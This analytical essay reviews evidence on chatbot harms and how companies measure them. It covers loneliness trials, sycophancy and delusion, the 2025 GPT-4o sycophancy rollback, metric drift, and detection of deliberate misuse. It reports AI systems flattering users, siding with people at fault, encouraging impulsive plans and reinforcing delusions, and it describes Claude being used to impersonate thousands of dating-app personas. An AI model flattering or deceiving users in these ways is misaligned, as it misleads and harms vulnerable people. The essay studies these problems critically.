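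These narrow intervals rule out a large average effect of warmth, but everyone in the comparison was talking to a chatbot. To estimate the effect of daily use, Kirk and colleagues compared the participants with 1,506 people in a separate trial who had only one session. People weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so this comparison is weaker.

The same institute also tested the effect of advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better or worse than the control group's. For ethical and safety reasons, the team didn't study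 people using chatbots intensively or in a crisis. A filter also replaced potentially harmful replies to 22 participants. These precautions were sensible, but they removed some of the harm that the trial might have detected.

### Comparing users with people who go without

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact, but mood and general well-being didn't change significantly.

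Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so few were giving up a companion. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots may replace small exchanges that keep people in touch, even when nobody is using the chatbots for company.

This is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use causes some loneliness, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and someone who agrees to two weeks without AI may make a point of seeing friends. The final survey was completed by 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the one-day group, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. About a fifth of the people who finished in the two-week group had used AI when they were supposed to avoid it.

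Another result makes it less likely that the correlations in the logs are causal. If hours of use made people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, but in this trial they benefited no more than lighter users. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more. However, participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates could have hidden a real difference.

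In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But with about 90 people per group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 SD, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The study would probably have missed an effect the size of the one Zhao and colleagues found.

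*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot. Over three weeks, people with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent as much time with other people as before but enjoyed it less. Because both groups had a chatbot, this comparison isolates the effect of flattery, and a neutral chatbot might do no harm.

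Some chatbots may do good. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that people who had one session with a chatbot designed to help with breakups had a sustained fall in distress compared with people who only filled in questionnaires. Different chatbots may have different effects, so a general answer about all of them may be of little use.

### Harms too rare for a trial

None of these trials could have shown whether chatbots cause psychosis or suicide. If a chatbot severely harmed one user in 1,000 over the course of a trial, the expected number of cases would be the number of users divided by 1,000, and chance could make the actual number higher or lower.

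| Aim | Chatbot users needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one case | About 3,000 |
| Five cases on average | 5,000 |
| A 95% chance of seeing at least five cases | About 9,200 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 | About 23,500, plus as many people without the chatbot |

The last row applies to most illnesses, because some people become ill without using a chatbot and researchers have to show that users become ill more often. At a rate of one in 1,000, the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues would have produced about two cases, with a 13% chance of none. If that is the annual rate, a four-week trial needs about 13 times as many people.

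The participants are also the wrong people to study for this kind of harm. Someone who answers an advertisement, talks to a chatbot for ten minutes a day and has researchers checking on them is unlikely to end up like Brooks.

A convincing study would combine random assignment with the scale of company logs. Exposing people to a chatbot that might make them psychotic would be hard to justify, but a company could test a protection instead by randomly giving half of a large group of volunteers a version that flatters them less. It could then compare how often people in the two groups have a crisis. About 47,000 volunteers, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, would be enough to detect a fall from two cases in 1,000 people to one.

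Such a study would still need records from outside the product. Classifiers could flag possible crises in the chats, but people might say less to a less flattering chatbot, as they can when they are monitored. With participants' permission, researchers could check hospital records to find out who had actually become ill. They could then use the chat logs to see whether the chatbot's encouragement came before or after the first sign of trouble. Phang and colleagues believe that users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being. That is reasonable, though the people most at risk may not volunteer. When nobody has run a trial, a sudden change of model, which affects everyone at once, can be a rough substitute.

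### How strong the case is for each harm

There is some evidence that using AI makes people lonelier, and some that lonely people use it more. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness by only 0.10 SD, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. This estimate comes from one trial with a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if giving up AI had no effect. Another team should repeat the trial before anyone bases a law on it. The true effect is unlikely to explain most of a large gap in loneliness between heavy and light users.

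The case that the chatbot is the cause is stronger for emotional attachment, because Kirk and colleagues changed only the chatbot's manner and attachment rose. Attachment was highest with moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot when they could have just left. But being sad to lose something is much milder than being unable to stop using it. Fang and colleagues also found no effect of voice or topic on dependence. No trial has yet shown that attachment to a chatbot leads to the kind of damage that would make a doctor call it an addiction.

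Bergson and colleagues, who searched the Vanderbilt records, describe the evidence on delusion as mostly case reports, opinion pieces and simulations. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a survey of people's AI use and risk of psychosis, but a survey at one point in time can't show which came first.

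Researchers have a plausible account of how a chatbot could strengthen a false belief. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his formula is right, and assumes that a chatbot is three times as likely to praise a correct formula as a wrong one. Each independent piece of praise then triples his odds, so three of them raise his confidence from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. If the chatbot praises everyone, he has learned nothing, but his only mistake was trusting the praise.

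*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops this idea with a simulation in which a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly logical user into a false belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found a similar effect in real people, who tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's default replies made them more confident without bringing them closer to the right answer. The experiment shows the chatbot changing what people believe, though being wrong about a puzzle is very different from psychosis.

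Chatbots may sustain delusions through more than flattery. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models how a user and a chatbot influence each other from message to message, and finds that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did the most to sustain delusional content. A company that trained its model to flatter less might therefore still find that delusional content persists once it appears in a long conversation.

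This and the detailed chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected make it likely that chatbots have worsened some people's delusions. It is much less certain whether chatbots often cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, and no existing study can give a rate.

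## Do good ratings and heavy use show that users benefit?

Trials of whether a chatbot benefits its users take months, but a company can find out within a day whether people like it and keep using it. The company could apply the principle of revealed preference and take high ratings and frequent visits as proof that users benefit by their own standards.

Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher and a widow, talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening and gives most of its replies a thumbs-up. A researcher who read her log might suspect dependence without knowing, as Ruth does, how quiet the house is, which of her friends are still awake at eleven and how she feels the next morning. She has had hundreds of chances to stop. She also has more reason than the researcher to decide well, because she is the one who suffers if the decision is wrong. Limiting her chats for her own good would be paternalism,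 overriding an adult's choice in the belief that someone else knows better.

Experiments give some support to letting users decide what they want from a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 Americans to discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which, and then to pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. More than half (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. They tended to say that it understood them best, which an adult may reasonably want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) also supports letting users decide. It mainly found that the benefit of emotional support from AI depends on users having chosen it.

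### When a choice is good evidence

Good ratings and heavy use show a benefit only if users know what they are choosing, want much the same things before and after using the system, can stop when they think they should, and have something else to choose.

If a chatbot praises all of a user's poems but she thinks it praises only the good ones, she is getting flattery when she wants honest feedback. Her return visits then show that she values the honest feedback she believes she is getting.

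The chats may also change Ruth's preferences. In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They may simply have learned that it helped, and they made the second choice straight after the first conversation, so the effect could have faded by the next day. But if a year of chatting makes Ruth less interested in her friends, "by her own lights" becomes ambiguous, because by December she might enjoy evenings that would have dismayed her in January.

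People can choose only among the options they have. If nobody else is awake, Ruth's choice shows that the chatbot is better than talking to no one. Sharma and colleagues found that in about a quarter of conversations where users showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude, the user's other sources of support were missing, estranged or rejected. For such a person, heavy use may be the best of several bad options. Taking the chatbot away could hurt them, but their heavy use is weak evidence that it is good for them.

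### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI relied on its users' approval and, by its own account, made the wrong decision. It explained what happened within days, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among other things. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes to how the model handled user feedback, memory and recent data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal,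 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on prepared questions about subjects such as maths and coding and on its behaviour in chat. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The only warning came from expert staff who try out each model by hand. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and style and didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back over these concerns, but released it because users had responded well.

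The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. It was flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

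OpenAI says that user feedback probably amplified the model's shift towards sycophancy, but the company had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't prove that thumbs-up ratings caused it. It is much clearer that the A/B test failed, because users approved of a version that the company withdrew within days. Feedback did help to expose the problem after release. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people give it to merely pleasant answers as well as correct ones.

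OpenAI promised to block future releases based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

### Approval of risky conversations

Anthropic's user ratings are also weak evidence of benefit. Sharma and colleagues applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average for all rated interactions, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

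When a transcript contained signs that the user had actually come to harm, approval fell well below average if Claude seemed to have distorted the user's value judgments or actions, but stayed above average if the user had adopted a false belief.

Approval fell partly because of how distorted actions were identified. The signs often included regret, such as "it wasn't me" from someone who had sent a message Claude drafted, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. The result for false beliefs is more informative. Someone who wrongly thinks Claude has helped him uncover a conspiracy against him has reason to be grateful, so he gives a high rating because of the harm, and a company that searched only its badly rated conversations would miss him.

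These ratings can't show that users would have liked a safer answer less, because each user rated only the conversation they had. As Anthropic points out, people who choose to rate a conversation also tend to have found it unusually good or bad.

Sharma and colleagues also examined whether users' apparent preference for risky answers would carry over into training. Companies often train a preference model, a program that predicts which responses people will prefer, and use its scores as a reward signal. The team generated 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each. The responses that the preference model scored highest were disempowering about as often as responses picked at random, so selecting by score did little to increase or reduce such replies. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless answers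 as well as helpful ones, which may be why its scores didn't reflect users' apparent preference for risky replies.

### Advice that takes the user's side

An experiment can supply the comparison that Anthropic's ratings lack. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

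The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight rounds with a chatbot that likewise supported or criticised them.

After discussing a real conflict, people who used the supportive chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who used the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive ones.

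People who had discussed a real conflict with the supportive chatbot nevertheless rated its responses about 9% better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. If a company had run this as an A/B test and looked only at ratings and whether people intended to return, it would have released the supportive version.

Participants also seemed unable to recognise the flattery, according to Stanford University (2026). Chatbots rarely told users outright that they were right, and often used neutral, academic language instead. When one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from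 an AI. Participants thought less of the advice when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Users who can't recognise flattery don't meet the information condition, and labelling the reply as AI-written doesn't change that.

The study had no neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. It also measured what people intended to do about their conflicts, which may differ from what they did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked about ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

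Deciding how often a chatbot should agree with people is difficult. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about the study's methods in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, which the blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human standard is an imperfect comparison, because people treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. People might not stay friends with someone who agreed with them as rarely as strangers on Reddit do.

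### Comfort now, cost later

Even someone with full information can make a choice that they themselves think is a mistake. Daniel, a student with an exam in the morning, is upset at midnight and wants to talk to a chatbot. The comfort is worth 10 to him now, and the harm from losing sleep will be 14 tomorrow. Like many people, he has present bias, which means he gives too little weight to what comes later. If he counts later harms at 0.6 of their real size, the lost sleep feels like 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, which is less than 10, so he opens the app. On reflection, he would count the full 14 and conclude that the chat left him worse off by 4.

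If someone had asked Daniel the day before, when the comfort and the harm were both in the future, he would have counted the comfort as 6 and the harm as 8.4, and decided to go to bed. An analyst can observe this reversal without deciding how much sleep Daniel should get, for example when a user sets a bedtime limit in the afternoon and tries to remove it at midnight.

Present bias doesn't show that most late-night chats are mistakes. If the harm from Daniel's lost sleep were only 7, the chat would be worth it both at midnight and on reflection. He makes a mistake only when the harm is between 10 and about 16.7. Above that, even the discounted harm exceeds the comfort, so he would stop. We can't tell from a log of his hours which chats were mistakes.

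*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment on social media use with about 2,000 American adults and six platforms. The researchers paid some participants to cut down, and let some set limits on their own future screen time. People used these limits and spent substantially less time on the apps as a result, which is hard to explain if they had already been spending as much time as they wanted. Using a model of habit and self-control, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Participants also reported that they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, a report from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute.

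The 31% figure depends on the model's assumptions, and people may use chatbots differently from social media. Self-control problems also don't explain the other 69% of use, so it would be wrong to conclude from the study that heavy users mostly don't know what they want.

### Longer sessions, happier users?

A company that cares only about its users' welfare can still misjudge what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host refills the bowl, assuming the guest wants more, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host's assumption would probably have been right.

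Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks at items, such as posts or videos, one after another. Each item has some chance, p, of appealing to the impulsive self, which then moves straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Once the user has had enough, further items are worth nothing to the reflective self but still take up time. On average the user sees p ÷ (1 − p) of these unwanted items before leaving.

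Suppose an item is worth 1.5 while the user still wants more and 0 after that, and looking at any item takes time worth 1. Each wanted item then brings a net gain of 0.5, and each unwanted one a net loss of 1.

| Version of the app | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Some pull (p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
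| Strong pull (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Some pull, more satisfying content (p = 0.5) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |

The last two versions both lengthen the average session from 11 items to 14, but one reduces the benefit to the user from 4 to 1, while the other raises it to 5.5. A company that measured only session length would count them as equal successes. If p rose to 0.9, the user could expect nine unwanted items, and opening the app would do more harm than good. A user who foresaw this would delete the app, so the company might see use climb steadily and then suddenly lose some of its heaviest users.

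Kleinberg and colleagues' model fits chatbots less well than video feeds, because a chatbot user has to type or say something to continue, which gives them more chances to consider whether they want to. A reply that ends with a tempting question might still draw users in somewhat as a feed does, but they don't estimate how strong this effect is for any real product. In their model, longer use can accompany either more benefit or less, so a company needs other evidence to tell which.

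### Whose judgment counts

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. A defender of revealed preference could object that Daniel is as much himself at midnight as at breakfast, and that people can feel guilty about pleasures that do them no harm. This is a fair objection to relying on any single expression of regret. It is weaker when someone decides in advance to limit their use, keeps the limit when they could drop it, and is still glad of it a month later.

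Asking people to judge their own use avoids much of the charge of paternalism because they set the standard. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 52 Americans let a program analyse their chat histories, which held more than 140,000 messages. It counted how often they had asked a chatbot to tell them what to think or do about personal questions, and how often they had asked for help in working things out themselves. Before seeing the results, only 12 correctly named their most common kind of request. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right, and four wanted to use it more. One participant felt "a little gross" about having asked so often what to do, and 19 said they intended to rely on AI less for judgments and decisions.

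An observer who only counted requests would have treated all 52 people alike, but their answers showed which of them wanted to change and which were content. One limit of the study is that a report contrasting "tell me what to think or do" with "help me work it out myself" may make the first sound worse, even though the researchers avoided mentioning any harms. Another is that they didn't check whether the 19 kept to their intentions.

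In another part of the study, people compared a chatbot's usual verdicts with replies that left more of the thinking to the user. Participants chose the less directive reply 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53.1% of the time when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. The question clearly affects the rating, but 53.1% is too close to half to show a real preference, and the second question came close to leading people to the less directive reply.

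Delayed ratings would be a better test than immediate ones. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot, then ask a week later whether they were glad they had a particular conversation. Suppose 80% of users approve of a flattering version at the time and 55% are still glad of it a week later, while a plainer version scores 70% and then 68%. The company would choose the flattering version based on immediate ratings and the plainer one based on delayed ratings. Delayed ratings can also mislead, because a user who is tired and no longer feels the comfort a chat gave them may undervalue it, and people who have left the service may not answer at all.

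People may also fail to recognise some harms even when they look back. Allan Brooks is unlikely to have complained about ChatGPT while he believed in his formula. In such cases somebody else has to check the facts. This needn't be paternalistic, because Brooks wanted a formula that worked, and a mathematician who tested it would have been applying Brooks's own standard. An observer who decided that Ruth ought to prefer bridge to chatting would be replacing her standard with a different one.

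Ibrahim and colleagues go further and doubt that offering a choice of styles will be enough, because most of their participants chose the sycophantic chatbot even after trying the others. They think companies will mainly have to change the models. This is a good reason not to make flattery the default, which a company has to choose for its users anyway, but a weaker reason to refuse an adult who knows what the chatbot is doing and asks for encouragement. In their three-week trial, the sycophantic version made people slightly less satisfied with other people's company but didn't measurably affect their emotional well-being. A company could tell Ruth about that result, offer to let her set a limit, and ask her again in a month.

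## Do signals keep their meaning when users and models change?

Suppose the company asks Ruth every month whether she is glad of her evening chats, and by autumn she says yes less often. The chats may have become worse for her. But the company may also have updated the model in July or reworded the question, or Ruth may now expect more from a chatbot than she did in spring. Anyone comparing this year's logs, ratings or complaints with last year's has to account for such drift.

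Drift has four main sources. First, users learn and form habits, so a woman who began by asking a chatbot for recipes may be telling it about her marriage six months later. Second, the mix of users shifts, for example when a product popular with programmers catches on among teenagers. Third, companies update their models, so the same message can get a different reply. Fourth, analysts revise their definitions and detectors. If a new classifier finds 80% of real cases and the old one found 40%, the number of real cases detected doubles even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

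### How a rate can double by itself

A change in the mix of users can have an equally large effect. In this invented example, a company checks 10,000 conversations in January and another 10,000 in December, using the same model and classifier.

| Type of conversation | January | Flagged in January | December | Flagged in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 7,000 | 70 (1%) |
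| Personal advice | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 3,000 | 330 (11%) |
| All conversations | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 10,000 | 400 (4%) |

The overall rate has doubled, but neither type of conversation is riskier than it was in January. A shift in the mix can also hide an increase in risk. If personal advice fell back to 1,000 conversations the next year while its rate rose to 20%, the overall rate would drop from 4% to 2.9%.

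An analyst can remove the effect of the change in mix by applying January's proportions to December's rates. That gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%, the same as in January. The adjusted rate shows whether the chatbot has become riskier for a given kind of use. The extra 200 flagged conversations can still involve harm, so a crisis service planning its staffing should use the unadjusted figure.

### The rise in ratings data from Claude

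Sharma and colleagues faced all of these difficulties when they looked for a trend in disempowerment potential. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only briefly, so they used about 500,000 interactions that users had rated, sampled month by month from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm to users became more common in the summer and less common towards the end of the year.

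The team scored every month with the same classifiers and instructions, so a change in detection can't explain the rise. The six riskiest subjects took up a growing share of the rated interactions, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so a shift in subject can't fully explain the rise either. These subjects are broad, however. Conversations about relationships might have moved from how to word a birthday card to whether to leave a husband, and the team would have counted both under the same heading.

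The rise roughly coincided with Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues doubt that the new models fully explain it, because the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping on the release date. Their doubt is reasonable, but the rate would also have climbed gradually if users moved to the new models gradually.

Signs of vulnerability in users also increased. Users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. People's lives may also have become harder, though Sharma and colleagues think a steady trend of that kind is unlikely.

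What people choose to rate can change too. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 500 of them because Claude got something plainly wrong. Another 25 of the rated conversations are risky, which is 2.5% of the total. If a better model cuts the ratings for plain mistakes to 100 and nothing else changes, 25 of 600 rated conversations are risky, or 4.2%. Claude would appear more dangerous, even though it made fewer mistakes and the number of risky conversations stayed the same.

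Different data would help to separate these explanations.

| Possible explanation | Data that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models reply differently | Replies from old and new models to the same messages | The newer models give more distorting replies |
| Users have become more open | A year of conversations from the same accounts | People disclose more the longer they use Claude |
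| More vulnerable people have joined | Rates by the date each account opened | New accounts start with higher rates, and older ones stay the same |
| People rate different conversations | A random sample of all conversations each month | The rate rises among rated conversations only |
| People's lives have become harder | Repeated surveys of the general public | Distress also rises among people who don't use chatbots |

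Several of the explanations may be true at once, as Sharma and colleagues suspect. Anthropic can't recover deleted conversations, but it could score a random sample every month from now on and store only the scores. The December 2025 sample would be a good starting point. Until then, the trend is good evidence that a growing share of the conversations users rated were risky, but weak evidence that Claude was harming more people.

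### Sudden changes as natural experiments

A sudden model update largely avoids the problem of changing users. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because something outside their control changes conditions for only some people, or for everyone at a known moment.

A comparison group strengthens inferences about the effect of a model update. Suppose that in the week of an update, messages showing heavy reliance on a chatbot fall from 50 to 30 per 10,000 among people who receive the new model. Among people who keep the old one, they fall from 50 to 45, perhaps because a school holiday has begun. The best estimate of the update's effect is a fall of 15 per 10,000 (20 minus 5). This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, which is doubtful if people chose which model to use.

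The analyst also has to choose how long after an update to measure behaviour. A week shows only users' first reactions, but over six months users form new habits, some leave and others join, and the company probably updates the model again. Even measuring on the first day may not isolate the effect of one change, because a single update can include several, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did.

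### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI switched ChatGPT's default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers before retiring it in February 2026. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, protesters described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors "cold" and "soulless".

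Some users' attachment to GPT-4o became apparent only when the model was removed. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who wrote, "I cried all morning", and another user who complained instead that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests that research on AI companions supports reading the protest over GPT-4o's removal as grief rather than a rational judgment about lost capability. The posts are more mixed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 of them and found that 402, or 27%, expressed attachment to the model. In 93 posts, the writer was both attached to GPT-4o and dependent on it for practical tasks. One user called its sudden removal a blow to business, and another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to". The 27% figure could be too low, since some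 people are embarrassed to admit in public that they miss a chatbot.

OpenAI removed the old model, introduced a new one and took away users' choice on the same day, so we can't tell from the August protests how much each change mattered. The February retirement is a useful comparison because OpenAI announced it beforehand. If grief was as common in February but complaints about disrupted work were rarer, the lack of notice probably caused many of the work complaints in August.

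The protests are good evidence that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, but attachment isn't necessarily harmful. To find out whether GPT-4o had been good for them, researchers would need to know how well these people slept and how often they saw friends, both before the switch and several weeks after it. Some might have been better off without the model after the initial shock passed.

The people who protested also can't be taken to represent everyone who used the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. Even if each post came from a different person, those people would be about one in 14,000 of the 800 million who used ChatGPT every week in late 2025. About 11% of the posts concerned collective action, and a campaign that urges its members to post will increase the number of posts even if no more people are upset.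 The posts also leave out most users who preferred GPT-5 and anyone who quit without posting.

People harmed by GPT-4o were also unlikely to campaign for its return, so a company that listened only to the protesters would overlook them. Most of the identifiable chats in the study of 19 people with delusions involved this model. OpenAI could have learned more by surveying a random sample of heavy GPT-4o users and counting how many paying customers went back to it when they could.

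### People who misuse AI on purpose

Most users don't know which signals a company is watching, but fraudsters, propagandists and hackers think about this and change their behaviour when a company catches them. AI companies describe some of these cases in threat reports.

A single message rarely reveals that a user is running a scam. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. A classifier that flagged every message about a scam might therefore flag more potential victims than scammers, so investigators look for patterns across an account or a group of accounts.

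Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud in which the operator of more than 20 dating apps had Claude play over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, whom the apps had promised human company. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play with a companion. The deception became clear only from the operation as a whole, in which thousands of characters worked for one business.

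Influence operations often repeat themselves. In September 2025, several apparently independent news websites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found that about 70 such sites shared the same hosting, and traced them to one Claude account and a French advertising agency. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts that wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, asked for short comments and cartoons attacking US technology policy, and had it edit their work reports. Many innocent people write in one language and ask for text in another, but the three behaviours together looked suspicious.

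Evidence from outside the chatbot also matters. A tip from a group of investigators led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts uncovered a supposed think tank whose website contained copied academic work.

In the hacking cases, one warning sign was the scale of an account's activity. A security tester and a criminal may ask Claude for the same piece of code, but the tester doesn't normally take data from dozens of unrelated organisations. Anthropic found individual operators attacking that many victims in parallel, with AI agents doing most of the work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) also reports a move from basic prompting to groups of autonomous agents. A count of suspicious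 questions typed into a chatbot could therefore fall while AI-assisted attacks became more common.

### What a falling count means

When a company's published ban count falls, misuse may have fallen or risen. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a chatbot and the company detects and bans 40% of them, or 400. The next year it bans 300. If it still detects 40%, the number of misusing accounts has fallen to 750. If it now detects only 20% because misusers have learned to attract less attention, the number has risen to 1,500.

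The number of bans is also a poor measure of the number of schemes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, which can include people who used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One account was behind the 70 news sites, while two linked Iranian surveillance units used 16 accounts. If Anthropic closes one large network of disposable accounts, its total may jump even though the number of criminals has hardly changed.

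Misusers may also move elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they seldom stick to one platform and may use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes an operation that came back after the company exposed it in 2024, and that also used other firms' tools to make videos. Some operations rely on people as well. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes a fake research centre run by Russian operatives. Much of what it published was apparently original work by Latin American employees who didn't know whom they were working for. If such an operation hired more people and used less AI, OpenAI would see less of it, but it would do just as much damage.

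A company can estimate how much misuse it misses by having its own staff imitate known schemes and counting how many its detectors catch. If they catch 40% one year and 20% the next, a fall in bans doesn't show that misuse fell. This method only tests for known schemes, so the company also needs evidence from victims. For its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group drew on activity in Gemini and on investigations of real break-ins conducted by Mandiant, Google's security firm. If investigators found more break-ins involving AI while Google was closing fewer accounts, misuse would probably have become less visible to Google or moved to other companies' models.

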